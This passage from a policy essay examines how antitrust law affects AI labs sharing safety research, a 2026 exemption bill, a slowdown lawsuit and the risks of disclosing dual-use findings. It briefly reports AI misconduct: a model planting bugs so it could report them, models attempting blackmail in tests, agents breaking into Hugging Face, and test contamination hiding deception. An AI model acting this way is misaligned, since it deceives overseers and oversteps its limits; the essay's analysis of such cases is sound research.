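| Planned AdBlue supplies using anonymised, combined data | No further investigation | Let an intermediary publish incident totals |

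AI labs could easily be tempted to do what the first row describes. Anthropic's early classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running a model. If three labs agreed that no safeguard should add more than 5%, they would fix how much safety their customers could buy. They would all save money, and none would have to worry that a rival might win customers with a safer model.

### Four things AI labs might do

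Felstead's analysis and the carmakers' cases suggest how US courts would probably treat four kinds of cooperation. Outcomes for AI labs could differ because the rule of reason depends heavily on the facts.

| Act | Likely test | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a failed method | Rule of reason | A promise not to try the method again |
| Sharing a vulnerability | Rule of reason, unless an exemption applies | An agreement to hide the flaw from customers |
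| Agreeing on a minimum test | Rule of reason | An agreement not to exceed it |
| Agreeing to delay a release | Probably the per se rule | Little could, since it is already the riskiest |

Lab A can send Lab B a memo about a safety method that failed, and Lab B can decide for itself whether to run the experiment. A plaintiff would have trouble showing that customers were harmed when Lab B avoided a known mistake. The legal risk is higher if the labs agree that none of them will try the method again. Lab A's experiment may have failed through bad luck, in which case the agreement could stop all of them from finding a safeguard that works. That loss would count against the labs because the joint-research statute requires courts to consider competition in research as well as in products.

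The labs also couldn't use duplication as a reason to divide their customers. In Felstead's example, one lab agrees to serve only businesses and another only consumers, to avoid duplication and inefficiency. This would be market allocation, which is illegal per se.

**Sharing a vulnerability.** Felstead expects exchanges of incident reports to raise few serious antitrust concerns. Some warnings may have stronger protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats for cybersecurity purposes. An attempt to steal a model's weights would fit this description well, but a model's tendency to deceive its users might not. Congress set the act to expire in September 2025 and at first extended it only for short periods, so labs would have to check that it was still in force before relying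 on it.

Labs usually have good reason to keep a new jailbreak secret until they have fixed it. An open-ended promise not to publish would look more like the American carmakers' agreement, under which no company could release results without the others' consent. A fixed deadline for publication would reduce the antitrust risk.

A shared minimum test can help customers compare models, and labs can still compete to exceed it. But members can use a standard to keep rivals out. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a standards meeting with people who voted against plastic pipes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the leading steel company could not escape antitrust liability by claiming the vote was political lobbying. Cohere's chief executive fears that the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could similarly be used to keep rivals out.

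The authority could seek protection under the joint-research statute as a standards organisation. It would need open procedures, a balance of interests, consensus, due process and a way to appeal. A body that only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic controlled would struggle to meet these conditions. Even if it qualified, the statute's limit on damages would protect only the organisation itself. Companies that took part in an illegal standard could still owe triple damages.

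**Agreeing to delay a release.** Labs that jointly hold back a product are restricting output. Felstead applies this to Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's proposal that labs pause work when a model shows dangerous abilities. A lab that pauses entirely on its own faces little antitrust risk, but labs that sign a contract to pause together face a considerable risk that a court will apply the per se rule.

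Labs could instead sign separate contracts with the same auditor, who would tell all of them to pause when one lab's model failed a test. Felstead thinks this might still be an illegal restriction, because one lab's failure would stop another lab's work. An independent auditor with objective tests would give the labs a better argument for the rule of reason. The labs could compare themselves to sports teams, which have to agree on some rules to have a game, though the comparison is weaker for labs because they can release models without any such agreement.

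OpenAI's charter makes a promise that could raise the same problem. If another safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead notes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own but would probably need the other company's agreement to assist it.

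Labs would not violate antitrust law by obeying a law that required them to pause. Government encouragement would protect them much less, as the American carmakers discovered. This difference would matter if the Standards Authority ever tried to coordinate the kind of slowdown that Hassabis proposed. The White House's request for common standards doesn't give the three companies permission to agree on release dates.

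## The dispute over an antitrust exemption for AI safety

An antitrust exemption is a statute declaring that specified cooperation between competitors does not violate the antitrust laws. In July 2026, four members of Congress proposed one for AI companies. Their bill would protect exchanges of information about dangerous AI and agreements to slow AI development. Labs need only the protection for exchanging information to avoid duplicating research, but most of the public argument that autumn was about the agreements to slow development.

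### The law and the fear of it

Antitrust law is the main obstacle to labs slowing down together, because the per se rule probably applies whatever their motives. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) adds that the features that would make a pause work also make it easier to attack in court. Labs would need firm commitments, a duty to notify each other, checks on compliance and consequences for cheating, and a plaintiff could use each of these to prove that an agreement existed.

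When labs want to exchange research, fear of antitrust enforcement is a bigger obstacle than the law itself, since most exchanges would probably survive the rule of reason. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that this fear may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models when they examined each other's systems in 2025.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes how legal uncertainty can keep researchers at competing companies from sharing safety findings. If a researcher finds a flaw that probably affects a rival's model too, whether she may contact her counterpart there depends on the facts, so a lawyer has to review the case. The review takes time, and a busy researcher may never ask for one. Employees of leading developers often name their lawyers' concerns as a central reason for not cooperating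 more, but they say this in off-the-record meetings, so outsiders can't check which projects the lawyers stopped. The article's authors also have a stake in the dispute because they developed a legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which later advised the bill's sponsors.

In testimony quoted by Just Security, Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, discussed distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. He said the Forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to talking about how to identify distillation. Because of antitrust concerns, he said, they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

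Commercial secrecy is a poor explanation for that silence, because all the labs lose when an outsider copies their models. According to a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. OpenAI and Google have released similar reports. The Forum's members had also signed an agreement in 2025 that covered attacks on models, but it evidently didn't reassure their lawyers enough.

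Meserole represents companies that would benefit from an exemption, though. His quoted remarks are about a common attacker, so they don't show that antitrust law keeps members from comparing failed safety experiments.

Anthropic wrote that "clarity on antitrust regulation would help determine whether and how" labs can collaborate on safety standards, Felstead reports. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also called for government action, according to Just Security. These statements show that the labs want less uncertainty, but a company that preferred to keep its findings to itself would also have reason to blame the law.

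### What an exemption would leave in place

Just Security calls antitrust fears a central factor but accepts that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. An exemption would reduce the legal risk of sharing research, but it wouldn't give a lab any reason to help a competitor.

In the earlier example of two labs, sharing a finding lost the giver 1 unit and gained the receiver 3. Suppose legal review and the risk of a lawsuit add 0.5 to the giver's loss. If the labs deal only once, withholding is better whether the loss is 1.5 or 1, so an exemption that removed the added loss would change nothing. If they expect to keep dealing and always notice when the other withholds, sharing is better when the chance of another round is above the giver's loss divided by 3. An exemption would then lower the required chance from 50% to 33%.

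An exemption should therefore help most where labs already have a good reason to cooperate, as they do in preventing distillation. It would do much less to persuade a lab to share a training method that makes its coding product more reliable than its competitors'.

In a press release from Senator Jim Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argues that if companies can coordinate on threats without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying ...". An exemption would also give outsiders a rough test of the labs' explanation. If the labs still shared little after getting one, commercial motives would become the more likely cause.

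### Six risks the bill covers

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July 2026 with Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides. The bill lists six risks. The examples in the last column are not from the bill.

| Risk | What it covers | Safety work that might qualify |
|---|---|---|
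| A. Foreign theft or misuse | China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | Comparing signs of a distillation campaign |
| B. Weapons | AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | Sharing the design of a probe for dangerous requests |
| C. Infrastructure | AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health | Warning rivals about an agent that damaged a power company's control software |
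| D. Loss of oversight | AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down, including by deceiving them | Reporting that a training method taught a model to hide its mistakes |
| E. Self-improvement | AI improves AI on its own, creating a substantial risk of A, B, C or D | Testing whether research agents obey limits on their work |
| F. Unauthorised access | Someone copies or tampers with AI, creating a substantial risk of A to E or acting for one of the four countries | Sharing a way to detect poisoned training data |

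All six dangers on the bill's list are severe, so it would exclude much of what safety teams do. For example, French-Owen saw OpenAI's staff working on hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons, but only biological weapons clearly fit the list. Labs collaborating on methods to make a chatbot more accurate, or less likely to leak a customer's data, would usually have to rely on ordinary antitrust law.

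### Sharing information and agreeing to delay

The bill would protect two kinds of conduct, and it treats them differently.

Organisations could exchange information about a covered risk or give each other assistance in dealing with it. "Assistance" includes software, hardware, data and staff, so labs could lend each other chips or researchers for a joint project, much as SEMATECH's members lent engineers. They wouldn't have to notify the government, so a researcher who found a risk could warn a rival lab the same day.

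This protection doesn't extend to price-fixing, dividing a market, monopolising, boycotts, or exchanging price or cost information. The ban on boycotts might complicate efforts to stop distillation. Labs could tell each other which accounts look fraudulent, but agreeing to cut off the same customer could look like a boycott, so each lab would be safer deciding for itself which accounts to close.

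**Agreed delays and limits.** Labs could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the particular risk and the scope of the restriction. They wouldn't need an answer, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The department would have to keep the notice secret, so the public might not learn of the agreement from the department.

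Just Security gives an example of why labs might want this protection. In a 2026 executive order, the government asked companies to let it examine new frontier models for 30 days before release, and officials had reportedly considered 90. A lab that offered 90 days alone could lose customers to rivals that offered 30. If the labs agreed to offer 90 days, they would be jointly restricting output, and the per se rule could apply.

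The list of conduct that stays illegal, such as boycotts and market division, applies to exchanges of information and assistance but not to agreed delays. For delays, the main protection against abuse is the requirement that labs act only to reduce a covered risk.

### What a lab would have to prove

Under the Senate bill, a lab could still face a lawsuit over a protected exchange. The exemption is an affirmative defence, so the lab would have to raise it and show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk.

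"Exclusive" still allows an insubstantial part of the activity to serve other purposes, and the bill doesn't set a percentage. If labs ran 20 joint experiments and one was mainly about making a model faster, a court would have to decide whether 5% was insubstantial.

A lab that receives information must also use it for security purposes and have "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses. It could restrict a list of suspicious accounts to its security team. An idea about training is harder to control because an alignment researcher who has read about it may work on a product the following week.

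The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction to stop an action that violates the antitrust laws. The exemption wouldn't protect the labs from the injunction if they failed to prove good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that their actions would probably increase the covered risks overall. For example, if labs agreed to hold back a model that finds software flaws because criminals might use it, the government might argue that the delay did more harm than good because hospitals could have used it to fix their systems first.

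### Lab A's memo under the bill

Of the covered risks, D, loss of oversight, is the closest to what Lab A's memo describes, because the model planted bugs so it could report them, which made its behaviour harder to evaluate. D requires a substantial reduction in people's ability to oversee AI, so Lab A would have a stronger case if it could show that the same behaviour would weaken the checks on more capable models.

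The exclusive-purpose test is a bigger problem because a model that admits its mistakes is both safer and a better product. Lab A would want records from the time showing that it sent the memo to help other labs avoid deceptive models. Lab B would have to show that its researchers used the memo for that purpose and that the lab took reasonable steps to keep it from its product teams.

The purposes listed in the bill include identifying, analysing, preventing and reducing covered risks, but not saving money or avoiding duplicated work. If the labs announced that they were exchanging memos to save 36 person-months, a plaintiff could quote the announcement to argue that saving money was a substantial part of their purpose. The labs would do better to argue that the exchange helps them find safer methods sooner, with the saving as a side effect. That would often be true, but it is an odd description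 of a register whose main benefit is that labs avoid repeating each other's failures.

The memo would probably pass the rule of reason anyway, so the exemption would be a second defence. Its value depends on how easily a court accepts research with commercial value as security work. A result on detecting deception in an unreleased test model should be easier to defend than a training recipe that all the labs plan to use in products.

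### Comparison with the 2015 cybersecurity law

The bill follows the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress passed to address a similar fear. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to exchange information about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies said in a statement that April that antitrust law shouldn't block legitimate exchanges. According to Just Security, enough uncertainty remained that Congress passed the act 20 months later.

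According to Just Security, the 2015 law may have done little to change what companies could lawfully do, but it made the rules much clearer. If that is right, the precedent suggests that a statute can be useful even when the obstacle is mostly fear of breaking the law. Just Security gives no figures on how much sharing increased afterwards.

The 2015 law covers technical signs of cyber threats, defensive measures and related assistance. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the law's wording already covers safety research, but thinks labs would be wiser to seek an explicit exemption. The 2026 bill names loss of oversight directly, which helps bring alignment research within its scope. It also adds protection for agreed delays.

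Unlike the 2015 law, which has relied on short extensions, the AI bill has no expiry date, so labs that set up a long-running exchange wouldn't have to plan for the protection to lapse. MeriTalk reported that Congress left a renewal of the 2015 law out of an earlier annual defence bill.

### The exemption and the defence bill

In June, Latta had tried to add a nearly identical exemption to a larger bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment would have required labs to notify the FTC as well as the Attorney General before a coordinated delay. It would have protected exchanges of information and assistance to coordinate a delay, whereas the July bill protects the agreement to delay.

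The July bill also makes the labs' protection harder for the government to remove. Under the June text, the Attorney General or the FTC could remove it by determining that companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably anticompetitive. The July version requires the Attorney General to win in court if the labs have met their burden of proof. This change would matter for research exchanges too, because officials couldn't withdraw the protection simply by changing their minds.

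Senators also turned to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. On 17 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that they had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. The exemption had not become law by then, and the next day a group of consumers told a federal court that Congress had enacted no exemption.

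### Amodei's essay and the labs' talks

Support for slowing AI development had grown over the summer. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools to slow development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. OpenAI agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said the industry might have to pace development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

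On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that labs should improve their models more slowly because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors. He also feared that a more capable group of agents with the same faults as those in the Hugging Face attack could cause catastrophic damage. He argued that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

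He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic could take the first step without an antitrust exemption because that step required no agreement with a rival. If the same evaluators later worked inside several labs, they might notice duplicated projects, though confidentiality rules could prevent them from telling anyone. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step were legally difficult. He wrote that the government didn't have to join the labs' conversations but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

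His plan is separate from research sharing, but the value of a slowdown depends partly on how labs use the time. If three labs spend an extra year running the same failed experiments, they gain less than if they exchange results.

Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework but saw no reason to wait for Congress or the agencies to act. OpenAI confirmed its talks with Anthropic and Google on 15 September, when they had been under way for several weeks. The talks weaken the claim that antitrust law prevents labs from discussing safety at all. However, they were about common standards, and OpenAI's confirmation doesn't show that the companies exchanged any research.

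### The lawsuit over the slowdown

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would give subscribers less for their money. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

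The plaintiffs don't accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns. Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' favourable replies as acceptance, so in their view the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

The plaintiffs would have to prove an agreement, and executives can share an opinion without making one. The essay proposes limits on the rate of progress but doesn't set a date or speed that the companies could have accepted with a short reply. The weeks of private talks might be more useful to the plaintiffs than the essay if documents show that the companies discussed release dates. The companies had not responded to a request for comment the day after the filing, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic,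 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). No court had tested any of the claims by then.

The complaint, as reported, does not challenge the exchange of safety research, but one of its arguments could discourage such exchanges. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision not to wait as evidence of intent. If that argument succeeds, a lab's lawyers may worry that even asking whether a research exchange is legal will help someone sue over it.

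### What the critics object to

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI's risks worse. He doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down. Even a sincere proposal can benefit the company that makes it, since a slower race gives competitors less chance to catch up.

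The Trump administration made a similar complaint in October, after AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. It called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, a Washington Monthly article, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They accept that labs may need to talk about safety, but not that they need an exemption to do it. They propose structuring the labs' safety talks instead, until what they call "real leadership" arrives in Washington.

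These objections are much stronger against an agreed slowdown than against sharing research, because slowing rivals protects a leading lab's lead, while giving them useful findings shrinks it. An exchange could still give the largest labs a lasting advantage if only they could join, since they would save research costs that smaller developers had to pay. A register could reduce this problem by admitting any developer that contributes and protects confidential entries.

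The bill's supporters mostly emphasise foreign espionage and urgent threats. Senator Jim Banks says American companies must be able to defend themselves together against China. Google's head of government affairs also expects the bill to help companies work on shared standards and benchmarks, according to Banks's office. Several of these aims need only an exchange of information, so Congress could pass the first protection, which covers such exchanges, without the second.

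### Guidance as an alternative

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected antitrust experts' views in November on how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities for safety reasons. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption. The most common answer was that existing law could handle genuine cooperation but that guidance from the agencies would help.

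One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that technology would outpace any law Congress wrote, and thought agencies could more easily update their own guidance. The second expert also didn't want officials to excuse harm to competition because of safety benefits, partly because the Supreme Court had rejected that kind of argument from the engineers' society. At least one expert was open to an exemption, fearing a slippery slope if companies coordinated without clear limits.

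The Chamber didn't ask about exchanging failed experiments or jailbreaks. Experts who oppose an exemption for slowdowns might accept one for research, or they might think it even less necessary because courts applying the rule of reason are already more likely to allow research agreements than slowdowns.

The lawyer Evan Miller also sees room under existing law, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have several routes with different degrees of protection and oversight. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, told the agencies to focus mainly on whether a collaboration harms consumers, for instance by restricting output or suppressing innovation. Under that test, sharing a memo about a failed method is much easier to defend than agreeing to a delay.

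New guidance seems possible. Felstead notes that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, voted against withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024, and the agencies were already considering replacements. Felstead also suggests amending the joint-research statute to let labs limit output when they can link the limits to a specific danger, under a transparent and time-limited process. Labs that only exchange results wouldn't need that change.

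Just Security objects that guidance can't stop private plaintiffs or states from suing, and that a formal review by the Justice Department or the FTC often takes months. That delay would be a serious problem for a lab that has just found a dangerous jailbreak, but it matters less for a register of failed methods, which labs would need months to set up. Labs could ask the Justice Department to review the register's rules once, before anyone contributed an entry. They could also notify the agencies under the joint-research statute to avoid the risk of triple damages.

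## The security cost of sharing dual-use findings

Sharing research can do harm even when it is legal. A dual-use finding helps make AI safer but could also help an attacker or speed up the development of AI capabilities. Sharing one can do three kinds of harm, and a precaution against one kind may do nothing to prevent the others.

The most obvious risk of sharing a dual-use finding is that it helps attackers. Suppose a lab discovers that its misuse filter often misses a certain kind of request. Other labs could use the discovery to check their own filters, but a criminal could use it to get past any filter that still had the flaw. This danger mostly ends once the labs have fixed the problem.

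A finding can also help rivals build more capable models. If a lab learns how to train a model to check its own work, its next model will probably be both safer and more useful. Besides the commercial reasons to keep such a method secret, sharing it carries a security risk, because it could reach a developer with weak safeguards or speed up the whole industry and leave less time for safety research. A confidentiality agreement doesn't help much, because the risk may come from the recipient's own use of the method.

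Other findings lose their value once people know them. The clearest case is a test that ends up in the training data of later models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes concerns that overlap between training and test data inflates models' scores. Suppose a model behaves deceptively in 20 of a test's 200 scenarios, and the next model's training data include half of the scenarios with the right responses. If the next model behaves well in those 100 and is as deceptive as before in the rest, it fails about 10 scenarios. It looks twice as safe, though it would be no safer in a new situation. This can happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the web in bulk.

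### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known safety method that also improved products. An early paper, Christiano and colleagues' *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), showed that people could teach a program by comparing examples of its behaviour. At the US minimum wage, the labour for 5,000 comparisons cost about $36.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the researchers trained GPT-3 to give answers that the second model scored highly.

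People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, people preferred the trained model's answers 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, the trained models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The same training made the models both safer and more useful, so OpenAI couldn't have published a method for one without publishing a method for the other.

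People disagree about how research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affected the pace of AI development. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay by someone who had worked on the method, argues that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at first because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. It also argues that as RLHF became more important, it became more certain that somebody would develop it anyway.

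A commenter on the essay thought the method was the main reason for ChatGPT's success, which had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter estimated that it had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Someone replied that this was only 2–5% of the commenter's own estimate of total AI investment, and might bring human-level AI forward by a week or two. The commenter accepted the percentage but guessed that this money sped up progress three to five times as much as other AI spending, because more of it went directly towards advanced AI.

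These figures are guesses, and the available comparisons are inconclusive. OpenAI had released one model trained to imitate highly rated answers and a later one trained with reinforcement learning. One participant saw only modest differences between them, but the models may also have been trained on different data.

Both sides are mostly arguing about whether researchers should have developed the method, not whether they should have shared it. ChatGPT could have attracted the same investment even if OpenAI had kept its training method secret. Publication mainly affected how quickly other labs could copy the method. If they would have worked it out within a year, OpenAI gave up at most a year's lead by sharing it, and other developers got models that made things up less often and followed instructions.

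### When publishing helps defenders more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes a framework for assessing whether published research is more useful to attackers or to defenders. Its usefulness to attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can put it to use. Its usefulness to defenders depends on whether they have the resources to look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can spread.

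Disclosing a software vulnerability often favours defenders, because the developer can usually write a patch and users can install it. Attackers may already know about the flaw or find it soon, so keeping it secret would mainly hurt the people who need the patch. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers have borrowed this conclusion from computer security without checking whether it fits their field.

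Applied to flaws in AI models, their questions give mixed answers:

| Question | Typical software flaw | Flaw in an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often | Often, if they can query the model |
| Can attackers use it? | Some flaws require programming skill | Some require only a well-worded prompt |
| Can defenders repair it? | Usually, by changing some code | Sometimes only in part, and retraining can be slow |
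| Can the repair reach everyone? | Only if users install it | At once if the developer runs the model, but perhaps never if people have downloaded it |

AI labs have a partial advantage in the last row. When a lab runs a model on its own computers, it can add a new misuse detector for every customer on the same day. But the developer of an open model can't recall the copies people already have, so publishing a flaw in the model could leave those copies permanently exposed.

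Labs can also be wrong about whether they have repaired a flaw. *The Attacker Moves Second*, for example, broke most of the published defences it tested, although the original papers had reported good results. A lab that publishes a flaw with a repair that fails under attack may help attackers more than defenders.

Several labs' models may also share a flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and found that all of them would attempt blackmail in some scenarios. A lab that publishes such a flaw after fixing its own model exposes its competitors, which may take longer to fix theirs. Suppose six labs each have an 80% chance of finishing a fix within 90 days, independently. The chance that all six finish is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so a fixed 90-day deadline would usually leave at least one model open to attack. Labs could extend the deadline for the slowest lab, but an open-ended promise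 to keep quiet carries more antitrust risk.

The argument for publishing is therefore weaker for flaws in a model's behaviour than for flaws in ordinary software. It is still strong for flaws in the software around a model, such as the code that checks a user's permissions, because a lab can patch them in the usual way.

### More recipients, more leaks

Sharing a finding privately avoids some of these problems, but the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking the finding, the chance that none of *n* recipients leaks it is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

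| Recipients | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 6 | 11% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 50 | 64% |

If a member of the Frontier Model Forum shared a dual-use finding with the other five members and the Forum's staff, it would have six recipients. Sharing it with fifty companies, universities and government offices would make a leak more likely than not.

The risk that a shared finding leaks depends on how many people read it inside each organisation. If each reader has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, to take an invented figure, an organisation with 20 readers has about a 2% chance of a leak. With 100 readers in each of six organisations, the chance of at least one leak is 45%. A lab can therefore reduce the risk a good deal by limiting access to the few researchers who need the finding.

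One careless recipient can add more risk of a leak than several careful ones combined. If five labs each have a 1% chance of leaking a finding, the combined risk is about 5%. Adding a sixth lab with a 20% chance raises it to about 24%. These figures assume that the labs' risks are independent, which they may not be. If all six keep the finding on the same system, for example, one break-in could expose everything on it.

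Helen Toner, who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, describes three thefts from AI companies in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking large amounts of confidential information, much of it about AI chips. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading labs.

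Toner adds that a secret about how to train a model may fit in one sentence, and that researchers often carry such secrets in their heads when they change jobs. A short memo is therefore easy to leak, and the lab that wrote it may never find out. This is one reason to remove training secrets from a memo even when every recipient has signed a confidentiality agreement.

### What silence costs

Withholding a finding is also risky, because other labs may leave the same flaw unfixed. Suppose Lab A fixes a flaw in its model that five other labs' models share. Attackers have a 2% chance each month of discovering the flaw themselves. If Lab A tells the other labs, each lab has a 2% chance of leaking it, and in the worst case any leak happens immediately.

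| What Lab A does | How long the flaw stays open at the other labs | Chance that attackers learn of it in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody | 12 months | 22% |
| Tells the five labs | 1 month | 11% |
| Tells the five labs | 6 months | 20% |
| Tells the five labs | 12 months | 29% |
| Tells fifty organisations, including the five labs | 1 month | 64% |

In this example, each extra recipient adds as much risk as leaving the flaw open for another month. Telling five labs is therefore worthwhile if it leads them to fix the flaw more than five months sooner. If nobody can fix it within the year, telling them raises the risk from 22% to 29%.

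That last result may understate the benefit of sharing. A lab that can't repair its model can still watch for attempts to use the flaw, limit access to the model, or postpone a release. But labs might find and fix the flaw without help in less than a year, in which case not sharing would do less harm. The calculation also treats every leak as equally harmful, although a leak to a journalist is different from one to a criminal group.

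When a lab finds a flaw that also exists in other labs' models and keeps it secret, most of the resulting harm falls on others. The lab would be blamed if it shared the details and they leaked, but probably not for an attack on a competitor that sharing could have prevented. Labs are therefore likely to share too little information about flaws, even when sharing would reduce the total risk.

When one lab improves its defences, attackers can also move to a lab with weaker ones. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that Chinese developers turned to copying abilities from Google's models after Anthropic and OpenAI made their own models harder to copy. The report doesn't indicate that the two labs kept their defences secret from Google.

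### Five ways to disclose a finding

Labs don't have to choose between publishing everything and saying nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe also treat disclosure as a spectrum. From most to least open, a lab could use any of these five approaches:

| Approach | What others learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everyone gets the result and the method | Nobody can take it back |
| Delayed publication | Everyone gets both, but later | Others may repeat the work while they wait |
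| Result without the method | Everyone learns what worked or failed | Outsiders can't check the result |
| Closed group | A few labs get the details | Someone may leak them, and outsiders remain exposed |
| Intermediary only | A third party gets the details and gives labs scores or brief answers | Labs learn little about why something happened |

Lab A's memo about its failed training method could go in the first row. It doesn't help anyone get past a safeguard, and no released model uses the method. Reading it would save a competitor time, but that is mainly a commercial concern. A model could learn from an account of planting bugs, so Lab A might label the text to let developers exclude it from their training data.

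Delayed publication works well for a flaw in the software that runs a model if developers can patch it within days or weeks. The affected labs would get the details at once, and everyone else would get them after the patch. Outside researchers could then check the patch and look for similar flaws.

A training method that makes models both easier to supervise and much better at coding is a harder case. The lab could publish test results showing that the problem is solvable but withhold the method. Regulators and customers would then know that a better safeguard exists. But this could increase duplication, because rivals would also know that a solution exists and would all start looking for it. The lab would have to judge whether delaying the spread of the new capability was worth the repeated work. If the method greatly reduced a serious risk and improved coding only slightly, publishing it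 in full would make more sense.

A closed group is the best choice for sharing a jailbreak that works on several labs' models and has no complete fix. Only the developers can change the models, so most other recipients would add to the risk of a leak without being able to help. The Forum's agreement already covers jailbreaks. But models from developers outside the group may be vulnerable to the same jailbreak, so members should agree in advance on when to warn those developers.

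A private test for deception should go only to an intermediary, which would run it on each lab's models and return a score with a general description of the failures. If the labs saw the scenarios, the test could lose its value even if no one leaked it to the public. Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials suggesting that testers can keep test data private while evaluating a model. The labs would still have to let the intermediary run their models, which exposes the labs' own secrets.

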